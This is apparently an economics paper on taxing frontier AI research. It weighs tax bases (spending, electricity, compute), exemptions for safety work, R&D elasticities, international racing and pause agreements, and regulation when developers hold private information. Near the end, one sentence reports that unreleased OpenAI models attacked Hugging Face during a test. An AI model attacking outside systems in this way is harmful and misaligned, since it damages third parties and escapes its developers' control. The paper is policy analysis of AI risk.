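Spending can also fall while research increases. If a firm replaces engineers who cost $100 million a year with AI agents that do the same work for $20 million, the tax on that work falls by 80 percent, and the firm can afford to run more agents. Cheaper chips would have a similar effect. A regulator who kept the same percentage rate would tax each experiment less every year, while AI made research faster.

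A spending tax would make all staff more expensive to employ, including safety researchers unless the law exempted them. An exemption might be easier to check than under a compute tax, because a firm's accounts show which team employs each person. But the firm names its own teams, so it could label other teams as safety teams to avoid the tax.

### Electricity

Electricity is the easiest of these bases to measure, and Virginia has taxed data centres' use of it at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour since 1 July 2026. According to BDO's *Virginia Enacts Unprecedented Electricity Consumption Tax on Data Centers*, utilities add the tax to monthly invoices, and data centres that generate their own power pay it directly to a state commission. The tax covers training, experiments and inference without anyone having to tell them apart, but also online shopping, video streaming and everything else data centres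 do.

The rate is far too low to slow AI research. Suppose an AI chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, and costs $2 an hour to rent. The tax adds about 1.7 cents an hour, or less than 1 percent. Wingfield (2026) reports in *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* that Virginia also kept its sales tax exemption for data-centre equipment. If the sales tax were 5 percent, the exemption would save $1,500 on a $30,000 chip, while the electricity tax on that chip, running constantly, would come to about $290 over the two years before the tax expires.

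The state also caps what it collects at $600 million a year, which corresponds to about 55 billion kilowatt-hours, and refunds any excess to data centres in proportion. Beyond that point, an operator that uses more electricity pays more, but the others get larger refunds, so the industry's total stays at $600 million. That makes sense for a state that wants predictable revenue, but it would be a poor model for slowing research.

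Firms can reduce what they owe under an electricity tax by using more efficient chips as well as better algorithms. If a new chip does twice as many calculations per kilowatt-hour, the tax on each calculation halves. The tax also depends on where the servers are, and *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) notes that a tax base tied to location shrinks if firms move their servers abroad.

### What happens to safety work

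A general compute tax applies to both safety research and capability research, just as an electricity meter records the power used for both. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, making compute more expensive helps only if θ is greater than α/β, that is, if more capable systems are much harder to make safe. They solved the model on a computer for many combinations of values and this result held each time, but they did not prove it mathematically.

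They do mention one piece of evidence that could point towards a low θ. A 2022 study by Bai and colleagues found that the results of training models to be helpful and training them to be harmless both improved at similar rates as models grew. If that also holds for frontier systems, a tax on all compute could make them less safe.

A compute tax that raises the risk of disaster could lower it instead if safety work were exempt. In the earlier example with θ at 0.5, halving all of the firm's compute lowered the odds of avoiding disaster by 16 percent. Halving only its performance compute, with safety compute unchanged, raises those odds by 19 percent. The exemption therefore matters most when θ is low, which is also when a general compute tax does harm.

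It is hard to decide which compute counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a firm could plausibly put it in either category. Faivre and Cen discuss reducing the tax for firms whose systems score well on safety tests, whatever compute they used. This avoids having to classify compute, but firms might learn to pass the tests without making their systems much safer.

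Exempting one firm by accident could also be dangerous. If a sales tax on compute missed a firm that owned its data centres, that firm would have cheaper compute than its rivals. Jensen and colleagues find that, unless θ is low, making compute slightly cheaper for one of two firms increases the risk of disaster. A very large price advantage reduces the risk, because the rival can no longer compete and the favoured firm can concentrate on safety. That finding assumes that firms care only about winning a fixed prize, and it might not hold if they also wanted AI sooner for its own sake.

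### Pushing research onto another path

A narrow tax can shift research toward areas it does not cover. A tax on large training runs, for example, might encourage work on methods that need less training but let models reason for longer. Those methods might be safer or more dangerous, and the regulator may not know which.

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models this problem with two competing technologies, A and B. Scientists choose which one to improve, and each industry uses the one that suits it better after tax. People learn whether a technology is harmful only by using it. By the second period, the regulator may know that A is harmful and still be unsure about B.

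Suppose each successful round of research adds 10 to a technology's value. Technology A has had two successes, so it is worth 20, but it does 15 of harm. Technology B has had one success, so it is worth 10, and it has a 40 percent chance of doing 15 of harm, for an expected harm of 6. After subtracting expected harm, A is worth 5 and B is worth 4. In Gans's model, five ninths of industries (56 percent) would ideally use A.

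If the government taxes A at its full harm of 15 and does not tax B, users compare 5 with 10, and only a third of industries choose A. The tax also drives too many scientists to B, because nobody charges B's users for the harm it might do. Gans calculates that the best tax on A alone is below A's full harm. With these numbers it is 7.5, half the harm. If the chance that B is harmful were 50 percent, the best tax on A would be zero.

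Taxing both technologies at their expected harm, 15 for A and 6 for B, also puts 56 percent of industries on A. Gans shows that such taxes lead scientists to divide their efforts correctly too, if the chance of success rises with the number of scientists in a particular way. But the taxes would fall on a technology that has not yet hurt anyone, which Gans thinks could be politically difficult.

Two assumptions limit how far these results apply to frontier AI. Gans models a tax on using a technology rather than on researching it, and the number of scientists is fixed, so the tax can change what they work on but not how much research they do in total. A tax on frontier research could reduce the total, which might be worthwhile even if some research moved to untaxed methods. Gans also assumes that even a harmful technology becomes worth using after enough progress. In the example, A does more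 harm than good after one success but more good than harm after two, so research on it is still valuable. If A might cause a catastrophe that no amount of progress could make up for, there would be no reason to reduce its tax to keep scientists working on it.

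## How much research a real tax would remove

A tax on frontier research slows it only if firms respond to the higher cost. Economists measure that response as an elasticity, the percentage by which research falls when its cost rises by 1 percent. A 10 percent rise in cost cuts research by about 10 percent if the elasticity is 1, and by about 1 percent if it is 0.1.

Nobody appears to have measured the elasticity for frontier AI. The evidence comes from ordinary corporate research, and mostly from governments making it cheaper.

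### How firms responded to past tax changes

One widely used estimate comes from *Do R&D tax credits work?* (Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen, 2002), which compared nine countries between 1979 and 1997. It found that a 10 percent fall in the cost of research raised the amount of research by about 1 percent in the first year and by just under 10 percent in the long run.

Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen describe their method in a working paper, *Do R&D Tax Credits Work?* (2000). For each country and year, they calculated a manufacturer's cost of research from interest rates and the rules on deductions, credits and corporate tax. They then checked whether a country's research fell when its cost rose, after allowing for permanent differences between countries and for trends that affected all nine. They estimate that firms close about 15 percent of the remaining gap to their full response each year,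 so firms need a little over four years to get halfway.

Canada offers the closest match to a research tax. After the government revised its tax credit in 1983, the cost of research rose by 37 percent, and research fell by 12 percent relative to output. A forecast that ignored the change in cost would have predicted a rise of about 1 percent. In a simpler version of the analysis, the elasticity was about 0.2 for makers of radio, television and communication equipment and about 1.3 for drug companies. The data cover only manufacturing, so they leave out software.

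Bloom and colleagues also cite several studies that treated the US research tax credit as a natural experiment and found elasticities of at least 1. They suspect some of those estimates are too high, because firms have some control over their tax position and may relabel other spending as research.

Until 2022, firms in the United States could deduct the whole cost of domestic research from their taxable income at once. A new rule then made them spread the deduction over five years, which made research more expensive because later tax savings are worth less. Cowx, Lester and Nessa (2025), in *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D*, calculate that a firm spending $304 million on research would have saved $63.8 million in tax under the old rule and the equivalent of $53 million under the new one. The after-tax cost of its research therefore rose by about 4.5 percent.

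Cowx and colleagues measured the effect by comparing firms whose financial year ended in December 2022, which the rule already covered, with firms whose year ended in the three months before, which it did not yet cover. The December firms cut research by an average of 4.5 percent relative to the others, which implies an elasticity of about 1 within a single year. The most research-intensive third cut it by 11.6 percent, which implies an elasticity of about 2.6.

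Those figures probably overstate the response to cost alone. In the first year, the tax saving in the example fell from $63.8 million to $6.4 million, so some firms suddenly had much less cash. Firms with easy access to money largely kept up their research and instead cut share buybacks and equipment spending. The average effect is also uncertain. Among firms whose accounts mentioned the new rule, the estimated cut was the same size but could have arisen by chance. However, many executives expected Congress to repeal the rule, so they may have responded less than they would to a tax they thought was permanent.

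### Current US law makes research cheaper

Congress reversed the rule in 2025. Morgan Lewis' *New Section 174A Restores Domestic R&E Deductibility* (2025) explains that firms can again deduct domestic research costs immediately, and that the change is permanent.

An immediate deduction favours research over investments that firms must write off gradually, but it does not make research cheaper than it would be with no corporate tax, because the government bears the same share of the cost as it later takes of the profit. The research tax credit, however, is clearly a subsidy. According to Cowx and colleagues, US companies deducted $327 billion of research in 2021 and claimed $22.4 billion in credits, or about 7 cents per dollar. A research tax of 7 percent would do little more than cancel the average credit.

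Pecoraro, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Present Value of R&D Tax Benefits in the United States*, found that research tax benefits were worth 36 cents per dollar to the average firm from 2012 to 2016, but only 23 cents to young, small, loss-making firms. The corporate tax rate has since fallen from 35 to 21 percent, so the deduction now saves firms less.

### The tax rate needed for a given cut

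Suppose a tax raises the cost of research by a fraction τ, and the elasticity ε stays the same at every tax rate. Research then falls to (1 + τ)^(−ε) of its old level. To cut research by a fraction c, the government needs a tax of

τ = (1 − c)^(−1/ε) − 1

| Elasticity | Tax for a 25 percent cut | Tax for a 50 percent cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the long-run estimate) | 33% | 100% |
| 0.5 (roughly the response after five years) | 78% | 300% |

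The response in the first year would be much smaller. With the first-year elasticity of 0.14 from the cross-country study, a 100 percent tax would remove only about 9 percent of research. Removing 25 percent in that year would take a tax of about 680 percent. These figures are not forecasts, because the largest cost change highlighted in the study was 49 percent. But if AI takeoff lasted only 18 months, as in Gan's main example, a tax that took years to work would come too late.

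These rates assume that firms can deduct the tax like any other research expense. If they could not, the rates needed would be about a fifth lower at today's US corporate tax rate.

### Why AI companies may respond differently

Frontier AI companies spend far more than the firms in these studies. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Much of that spending will happen over several years, and some of the compute will serve customers. If half of the $517 billion went to research, the share Gan assumes for racing firms, a 33 percent tax would add about $86 billion to Anthropic's costs.

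An extra cost of that size might force a company to slow down. But investors who will finance $517 billion of compute may also finance the tax if they think the winner will earn trillions.

In Gan's racing model, the tax needed to reduce research depends on the size of the prize. Gan does not do this calculation, but the model's formulas imply that three racing firms would cut research from 50 to 25 percent of their compute if each percentage point used for research cost them about an extra 0.12 percent of their stake, which is what they expect to own at the end. Suppose a firm's compute costs $500 billion over the whole period, so that each percentage point costs $5 billion. The tax would then have to be about 24 percent if the firm's stake is $1 trillion, and about 120 percent if it is $5 trillion.

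The model leaves out what firms earn from customers in the meantime, and those earnings should make them more responsive to a tax. A company can avoid a tax on research compute by using the same chips to serve customers, and it can do so quickly. In most industries, half or more of research spending goes to paying scientists and engineers, and a company that lays them off loses what they know. Moving chips from experiments to customer requests involves no such loss, so AI companies might respond in months rather than the years manufacturers took.

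Companies with plenty of money may cut their research less in response to a tax. The US firms that kept up their research in 2022 had other spending they could cut, as do Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta.

Even a large cut in research may not make AI much safer while compute keeps growing. In Gan's model, halving the research share lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75 to 66 percent.

### When the tax misses some of the research

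Suppose the tax covers 60 percent of frontier research and the elasticity is 1. A 33 percent tax then reduces covered research by 25 percent but total research by only 15 percent. To reduce the total by 25 percent, the government would need a tax of about 71 percent. If two fifths of the research that firms gave up reappeared in an untaxed form, the tax would have to be about 230 percent.

When one firm cuts its research, its rivals may cut theirs too. Gan calculates what happens if one of three racing firms cuts its research to the 0.06 percent of compute that a common rule would set. The other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. A common rule would lower it to 6 percent, so slowing one firm achieves only 27 percent of the gain from slowing all three. If the firm cut its research only to 10 percent of compute, the others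 would reduce theirs to 46 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 68 percent.

The other two firms slow down because they are now more likely to win. Each expects to own more at the end, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe and less to gain, relative to its stake, from a further lead. But Gan finds that rivals respond to a small amount of restraint by slowing down only if the prize is large compared with the business every surviving firm keeps, and that they speed up if it is small. For rivals to slow down, the prize has to be more than three times as large as that business when there are three firms, and more than eight times when there are four.

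A tax on one firm alone is unlikely, but a sales tax on compute could unintentionally have nearly the same effect if only one of the leading firms rented its chips.

### Research that moves abroad

In the cross-country study, Bloom and colleagues also looked at the cost of research in the foreign country where each country's firms invested most. When research became more expensive there, firms did more of it at home. The estimates are imprecise but consistent with the foreign cost mattering as much as the domestic cost. If it does, raising the cost in every country at once would have no effect on the amount of research, and the long-run elasticity of about 1 would measure only how readily research moves. Similarly, a 2009 study by Wilson, cited by Cowx and colleagues, found that research tax credits mainly affect where firms do research rather than how much they do.

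A government that wants to attract research may not care whether the extra work is new or comes from another country, but the difference matters when the goal is to slow AI, because research that moves abroad still advances the technology.

US law currently discourages American companies from moving research abroad. The Tax Foundation notes that they must spread deductions for foreign research over 15 years. At a discount rate of 8 percent, this makes foreign research about 11 percent more expensive after tax than domestic research with the same pre-tax cost. A US tax of more than 11 percent that applied only to domestic research would make it more expensive than research abroad.

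A frontier company may be able to move its research abroad without moving its staff. Engineers in California can run experiments on chips in another country, so a tax on compute in US data centres would be easier to escape than a tax on researchers' pay. The government could instead tax US companies on their research anywhere in the world. Renting foreign chips would then not lower their tax, but investors might put more money into foreign companies.

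Companies can move profits even more easily. Irwin and colleagues describe how multinationals transfer ownership of digital assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. This reduces what they owe under a tax on profits, but it would not reduce what they owe under a tax on the chips or staff they use for research.

### A rival that is months behind

A national tax also raises the problem of foreign companies that don't pay it. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel note that people see rules for AI developers as holding back only American firms. The AI Futures Project estimates that US companies are four to eight months ahead of China's, but that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods.

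Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows why catching up could take longer than the size of the lead suggests. A follower makes progress through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying slows down as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. If the follower has been keeping pace and its own research advances at a steady speed, then

catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

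where u is the progress it makes by copying divided by the progress it makes on its own. If it copies nothing, it closes a six-month lead in six months. If copying supplies about 80 percent of its progress, u is about 4 and it takes 12 months. Nobody has measured that 80 percent. Gan infers it from the AI Futures Project's estimates of the lead and the catch-up time.

Next, Gan considers a leading country that slows down while the follower races. If the leader's research share is 0.06 percent, the level that would suit three domestic firms with no foreign rival, the follower overtakes it after about 13.6 months.

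| Leader's research share of compute | Global probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 50% (both countries race) | 80% |
| 2.5% (the best fixed share that keeps the lead) | 57% |
| 0.85% (the lowest share that keeps the lead) | 72% |

A national tax can therefore be too high even for a government that cares only about preventing a catastrophe. When the leader slows from 2.5 to 0.85 percent, its own research becomes safer, but the follower has more time to reach dangerous capabilities, and Gan assumes that the follower's safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's. At the best share, the follower accounts for 33 of the 57 percentage points of risk.

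These results assume that the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country completes the takeoff. If each country remains dangerous until it completes its own takeoff, the risk is 99 percent when both race and 83 percent at the 2.5 percent share.

A government can set a higher tax if it also slows the follower. Gan considers a leader that pauses for as long as it can without losing its lead. With no other measures, the leader can pause for 12 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 29 percent. If better security halved the rate of copying, the leader could pause for about 15 months and the risk would fall to 18 percent. If chip restrictions slowed the follower's own research by a quarter, the leader could pause for 13.5 months and the risk would fall to 24 percent.

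The AI Futures Project adds that American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined government. If they race, China could steal very capable systems soon after they are built, while a slower pace would leave time to improve security. On that view, a national tax might even increase the US lead at the most dangerous stage.

### Border charges and treaties

A border charge would make foreign developers pay a tax on the research behind any AI they sold in the country, so that domestic firms did not lose customers to untaxed rivals. Collecting it on sales would be practical because, as Irwin and colleagues point out, a tax at the point of sale applies wherever the company hosts its model. But their token tax depends on how much a model is used, so a charge meant to match a research tax would also need an estimate of how much research went into each model, and foreign companies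 would have little reason to help produce one.

The charge would slow foreign research only to the extent that foreign companies depended on the market. A company that made a tenth of its profits there could avoid the charge by giving up that tenth. A company that sold only in its own country, or released its models for anyone to run for free, would owe nothing.

An international tax would slow research more than a national one. If every country with frontier developers charged the same rate, firms could not escape it by moving, and no country would lose its lead by collecting it. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing US companies alone could gain a year or so, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

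Gan models an agreement to pause, which corresponds to a tax high enough to stop research. If both countries pause for 12 months, the probability of catastrophe is 27 percent, barely lower than the 29 percent when only the leader pauses. A joint pause helps mainly because it can last longer. A 24-month joint pause lowers the risk to 7 percent, and a 36-month pause lowers it to about 2 percent. But if the danger lasts until both countries finish, the risk with a 24-month pause is still 79 percent.

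Such an agreement gets harder to keep over time. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country secretly broke the agreement, the faster it could advance. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, but less than six if it cheated after two years. The countries would have to spend more and more on monitoring to catch a cheat in time. Using invented values for what each side stands to gain, Gan finds that monitoring is worth its cost for about 19 months, or about 32 months if it costs half as much.

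An agreement on a tax rate would need much of the same monitoring, because each government would have to know how much research the other's companies were doing. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the United States and China start by telling each other where their major AI data centres are and what their systems can do.

A government could also undermine a tax agreement by collecting the agreed tax and then returning the money to its companies as a research subsidy, which would leave the price of research unchanged. Inspectors could not detect this by counting chips, so they would also have to examine each country's grants, loans and electricity prices. If an agreement limited research compute directly, a subsidy could make research cheaper, but companies still could not use more compute than the limit allowed.

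## Taxing a developer who knows more than the regulator

An AI developer learns things about its models that a regulator never sees. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) gives the training data, model design and training procedure as examples, and notes that trade-secret protection often keeps them from regulators. A regulator without access to the model has to judge it by its behaviour on a limited set of tests. A corrective tax depends on the regulator's estimate of the harm, so it could be badly wrong when the developer acts on information the regulator lacks.

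Koh and Sanguanmoo study a regulator who does not know what, if anything, the developer will learn, or how soon. In the 2024 version of *Robust Technology Regulation*, they look for the rule that maximizes the regulator's lowest possible welfare across all the ways the developer might learn. The best rule is a fixed fee for starting research, with no charge for further units up to a hard cap.

### One developer and a private test

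In the model, one developer raises a technology level l from zero and cannot lower it again, because nobody can unlearn how to build something. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and both sides initially believe it is beneficial with probability μ. As the level rises, the developer may receive private news and update its belief, but the regulator receives none. The regulator announces in advance how much the developer will owe depending on the level at which it stops, and the developer chooses when to stop. At any given belief, the developer wants to go at least as far as the regulator does, perhaps because some of the harm falls on other people.

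The following illustration returns to the paper's first example, in which the developer gains or loses a fixed amount per unit and the regulator suffers an extra loss of l² if the technology is harmful. Here the gain or loss is 1 per unit, the highest possible level is 10, and both sides start 75 percent confident that the technology is beneficial. Before tax, their expected payoffs are

developer: U = (2μ − 1)l

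regulator: V = (2μ − 1)l − (1 − μ)l²

The regulator also counts any revenue it collects.

Without a tax, the developer expects to gain 0.5 per unit and goes to level 10, which gives the regulator a payoff of −20. As before, under a flat tax the developer either goes to level 10 or doesn't start. A tax of 0.6 is enough to keep it at zero, so welfare is also zero.

Suppose the developer can run a safety test before it starts. The test detects a quarter of harmful technologies and never raises a false alarm. One time in sixteen, the test detects a danger and the developer gives up. Otherwise, the developer's belief that the technology is safe rises to 0.8, so each unit is worth 0.6, just enough to cover the tax. If the developer goes ahead when it expects to break even, it continues to level 10. The regulator then expects −14 from the technology and collects 6 in tax, for a total of −8. Averaged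 over both test results, welfare is −7.5.

The test is genuine, and the developer is right to be more confident after passing it. But a regulator that shared the developer's belief of 0.8 and ignored revenue would want to stop at level 1.5. Passing the test persuades the developer to pay the tax even though the result is too weak to show that level 10 is safe.

### The fee and the cap

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem gives the rule with the best guarantee. If μ₀ is the starting belief and the developer earns nothing at level zero, the rule is

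cap: the level L that maximises U(μ₀, l) + V(μ₀, l)

fee: U(μ₀, L)

Because the fee takes everything the developer expects to gain, the regulator maximises the sum of both payoffs. In the illustration, that sum is l − l²/4, which is highest at level 2. The developer pays a fee of 1 and may do as much research as it likes up to level 2.

| Rule | Welfare if the developer learns nothing | If it passes or fails the test above | If it learns the truth at once |
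|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | −20 | −13.1 | 7.5 |
| Tax of 0.6 per unit | 0 | −7.5 | 12 |
| Tax of 0.72 per unit | 0 | 0 | 12.9 |
| Fee of 1 and cap of 2 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

To prove the theorem, Koh and Sanguanmoo find an upper limit on what any rule can guarantee the regulator. The developer might learn nothing, in which case it would take part only if it expected at least to break even. The regulator could then get no more than the highest combined payoff at the starting belief, which is 1. The fee and cap reach that limit when there is no news.

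The rest of the proof shows that news never makes the result worse. The developer always pays the fee, because it could ignore any news and still break even on average. It then goes to the cap, as it would have without news, unless the news is bad enough to make it stop early. The regulator is more cautious than the developer at any belief, so it also prefers these early stops to going on to the cap. Early stops can therefore only raise welfare above the 1 that the regulator would get, on average, if the developer always went to the cap.

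This is why the rule has no charge per unit below the cap. Suppose the regulator replaced the fee of 1 with a tax of 0.5 on each of the two permitted units, and the developer's belief then moved to either 0.7 or 0.8 with equal probability. At 0.7, the developer expects 0.4 per unit, less than the tax, so it stops at once and pays nothing. Expected welfare is 0.7, compared with 1 under the fee. A developer that has already paid a fixed fee has no such reason to stop. A yearly fee can also push a firm further by leaving it with less to lose, and charging the fee only once, at the start, avoids this.

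The same rule gives the best guarantee if the developer decides what to learn and pays for the information, or if it learns by waiting as well as by doing research. Asking the developer to report what it has learned does not improve the guarantee, since in the worst case it has learned nothing. If the regulator also learns, however, the cap should change with the regulator's information or, as *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) proposes, limit how fast the technology may advance.

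Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their rule to a regulatory sandbox, which lets firms test new products within limits and without all the usual rules. By 2020, more than 50 jurisdictions had some form of sandbox for financial technology, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI. The comparison is loose because firms can usually choose whether to enter a real sandbox, whereas the theorem requires a cap that no developer can avoid.

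Wei and Zou (2025) find a similar pattern in *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy*, which considers a monopolist whose costs the regulator cannot observe. If intervention is worthwhile and certain conditions hold, the best policy leaves prices below a benchmark untaxed and taxes higher prices at rising rates, which can become prohibitive.

### The worst way to learn

Koh and Sanguanmoo's second theorem describes how learning does the most damage under a rule that leaves the developer wanting to go further than the regulator. The developer either receives bad news, which proves that the technology is harmful, or hears nothing. As long as it hears nothing, its confidence grows. If G(l) is the chance that bad news arrives by level l, then a developer that has heard none by that level has a belief of

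μ₀ / (1 − G(l))

If the regulator's marginal loss from a harmful technology grows relative to the developer's as the level rises, the theorem also gives the worst pattern of learning. The developer first gets no news for a while. Bad news then arrives just often enough to keep a developer that has heard none indifferent between stopping and continuing. Under this pattern, a beneficial technology always reaches the highest level, while a harmful one goes as far as it can before the developer learns that it is harmful. The safety test in the illustration is a simple case in which all the bad news comes at the start, and no other way of learning would make the tax of 0.6 do worse than −7.5.

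The prospect of learning more later makes this worse. A developer that expects a warning if something is wrong will go further than its current belief alone would justify, because it plans to stop when the warning comes. A flat tax raises the confidence the developer needs to keep going, but the developer can gain that confidence if more warnings along the way rule out more of the harmful cases.

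AI might produce this pattern if its harms are rare and extreme. Each new model that causes no disaster is some evidence of safety, so developers can reasonably become more confident even while the remaining risk is too high for everyone else. Sam Altman has argued that releasing AI gradually and learning from experience is the best way to make it safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo reply, in a 2025 revision of their paper, that learning alone should not reassure anyone, because a small amount of learning can be worse than none.

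Even a cautious developer can go too far. In the paper's second example, the technology is worth l if it is beneficial and −l if it is harmful. The developer and the regulator each value an outcome W at −e^(−γW), where a higher γ means a stronger dislike of risk. In the table below, the developer's γ is 1, and bad news arrives just often enough to keep an untaxed developer going. The regulator's expected loss is the remaining chance of harm multiplied by how bad the regulator considers that harm.

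| Level | Confidence the developer needs to go on | Expected loss if the regulator's γ is 3 | Expected loss if it is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 7.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 20 | 0.2 |

By level 3, an undisturbed developer is almost certain that the technology is safe, but the regulator with a γ of 3 expects a bigger loss than before. The harm grows faster than the chance of harm shrinks, so the total loss grows without limit if the technology does. This happens when the regulator's γ is more than twice the developer's. The main text of the 2024 paper also gives the condition as twice the regulator's γ exceeding the developer's, but the appendix's calculation supports only the first version. A regulator with a γ of 1.5 would meet the misprinted condition, yet its expected loss falls as the level rises.

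Koh and Sanguanmoo's proof of this unlimited loss assumes that the developer pays no tax. Any flat tax would prevent it in this example, because each additional unit is worth less to the developer than the last. With a tax of 0.1 per unit, the developer would stop by level 2.3 even if it were certain that the technology was safe. A flat tax would not prevent unlimited loss in the first example, where returns never diminish. If the highest level in that example were 100 instead of 10, the same safety test under a tax of 0.6 would reduce expected welfare to about −1,760.

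### What the guarantee costs

The fee and cap give up a lot of welfare to avoid the worst case. In the illustration, a flat tax of 0.72 never produces negative welfare, because the developer pays it only when at least 86 percent confident, and the revenue then makes up for the remaining risk. The tax's guaranteed welfare is 0, only slightly below the 1 from the fee and cap. But if the developer learns the truth at once, the tax yields 12.9 and the fee and cap only 2.5, because the cap stops a technology that the developer knows is safe. If the developer will either learn the truth at the start or learn nothing, the tax has higher expected welfare as long as the chance of learning the truth is above about 9 percent.

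Koh and Sanguanmoo argue in defence that a regulator may have no sound basis for such a probability. They cite a survey of experts and forecasters on extreme risks from AI, in which the estimates at the 25th and 75th percentiles differed by a factor of about 100. They add that finding the best rule for a particular set of beliefs about learning is usually intractable. Setting a safe flat tax also requires other knowledge, such as the highest level. If that were 100, the tax would have to be at least 0.96 to rule out negative welfare.

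The regulator would also have to know what the developer stands to gain. If each unit earned or cost the developer 1.5 instead of 1, a developer with no news would pay the tax of 0.72 and go to level 10, leaving the regulator with −12.8. The fee and cap would still give the regulator 1. But a developer with less to gain might refuse to pay the fee. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a regulator who knows only the range of possible payoffs should set the fee and cap for the developer with the least to gain. If each unit might earn or cost the developer as little as 0.5, the fee would fall to 0.375 and the cap to 1.5, and the regulator would be guaranteed 0.56.

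The fee is harder to defend than the cap. At level 2, the regulator's expected payoff from the technology itself is zero, so the whole guarantee of 1 comes from the fee. Counting that revenue makes sense if the public's gains come on top of the developer's profit. But if the regulator's payoff already includes that profit, the fee is only a transfer, and adding it counts the same money twice. In the 2025 revision, Koh and Sanguanmoo leave revenue out of welfare, and the developer no longer pays a fee for research up to a cap. In the illustration, that change lowers the cap from 2 to 1 and the guarantee from 1 to 0.25.

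Dropping the fee also avoids a timing problem. The developer in the 2024 model decides whether to pay before it receives any private information, but OpenAI or Google would already have a great deal of it when such a law took effect. With a fee of 1, a developer with a belief of 0.75 expects zero profit, so one whose private belief had fallen to 0.74 would not pay. The research would stop and welfare would be zero, below the supposed guarantee.

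Rivalry weakens the case for leaving research untaxed below the cap. A lone developer that receives bad news stops because continuing would cost it money. A racing firm might continue anyway. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms race even when they expect it to leave them worse off. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest treating an arms race as a single firm that is more willing to take risks. This accounts for the firms' eagerness, but not for the chance that one firm learns from another's decision to stop, or that a firm outside the regulator's reach ignores the cap.

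### When the developer is more optimistic

Guerreiro and colleagues instead study a developer and a regulator who see the same test results but start with different beliefs about how dangerous an AI algorithm is. The regulator does not know what the developer believes. The researchers assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and ask whether a Pigouvian tax can still work.

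The tax's effect depends partly on when the government collects it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a licence to use the algorithm sells for 10. Society expects each licence to cause 12 of harm to other people, while the developer expects 4. If the developer must pay for the harm after it happens, it expects to keep 6 and releases the algorithm, although society expects a loss of 2. If it must pay society's estimate of 12 in advance, it does not release the algorithm. In the model, the developer suffers the harm like any household and underestimates its own share, so the tax needs a correction, which is negligible when there are millions of households.

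An upfront tax works less well when the developer can first test the algorithm on a limited number of users. Suppose there are 1 million potential users, and a test on n of them has a √(n/1,000,000) chance of showing whether the algorithm is safe. Testing causes a net harm of 2 per test user. This information is worth 1 per potential user to society, because the algorithm could then be released only if it was safe. The best test for society has 62,500 users.

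A developer that pays for the expected harm in advance but thinks a good result is twice as likely as society does values the information at 2 per potential user. It would test the algorithm on 250,000 people. An extra tax of 2 per tester would bring the test back down to 62,500. But under the same tax, a developer that shared society's beliefs would test on only 15,625 people, which is too few. The regulator can't rely on asking developers what they believe, because they would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. The best flat tax is therefore a compromise across the types of developer the regulator might face, and it will generally be too high or too low for the actual developer.

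Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a two-stage rule. If society expects little harm, the regulator approves the algorithm immediately. Otherwise, it sets a maximum number of testers, 62,500 in this example. Every type of developer tests on that number, because none wants a smaller test. After the test, the regulator either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the algorithm. In their model, this rule achieves the best possible outcome without the regulator learning what the developer believes.

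Their argument against taxes applies only to flat rates. In an appendix, they construct a tax that takes all of the developer's revenue, and more than all of it during the testing stage, unless the developer chooses exactly the number of users the regulator wants. This tax achieves the same outcome as the two-stage rule, but it is in effect a quantity limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap is likewise equivalent to a tax that suddenly becomes prohibitive.

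The two-stage rule depends on the regulator seeing the test results. If an AI company could keep them private, the regulator would be back in the situation Koh and Sanguanmoo analyze, capping models without that evidence. Amodei has proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company. Besides checking compliance, they would make it possible for the regulator to approve models based on their test results.

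The rule also regulates the release of an algorithm that already exists. In a 2024 version of the paper, Guerreiro and colleagues let the developer choose how innovative its algorithm will be, and more innovation brings more uncertainty about harm. Testing and approval then no longer guarantee an efficient outcome, because the developer may choose the wrong level of innovation. That choice is the main concern for a regulator of frontier research. The model also assumes that a withdrawn algorithm does no further harm and that harm comes only from use by customers, but the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased and undergoing a test.

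### Charging for harm after it happens

Liability has a great advantage when the developer knows more than the regulator, because the regulator does not need to know the developer's belief. Suppose the developer in the first illustration had to pay the extra loss of l² if its technology proved harmful. It would face the same payoffs as the regulator and choose the level the regulator would want, whatever it learned. It would stop at level 1 if it were 75 percent confident and at level 4 if it were 90 percent confident.

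Bankruptcy can undo this completely. Suppose the developer can pay at most 4, while the extra harm at level 10 is 100. At the starting belief, level 1 gives it an expected profit of 0.25. At level 10 it expects to gain 5 before liability, and a 25 percent chance of paying 4 costs it 1 on average, leaving an expected profit of 4. It therefore chooses level 10, as it would without liability. The table shows how much the developer must be able to pay before it prefers the right level.

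| Developer's confidence | Best level | Payment needed to deter level 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 | 19 |
| 80% | 1.5 | 28 |
| 90% | 4 | 64 |

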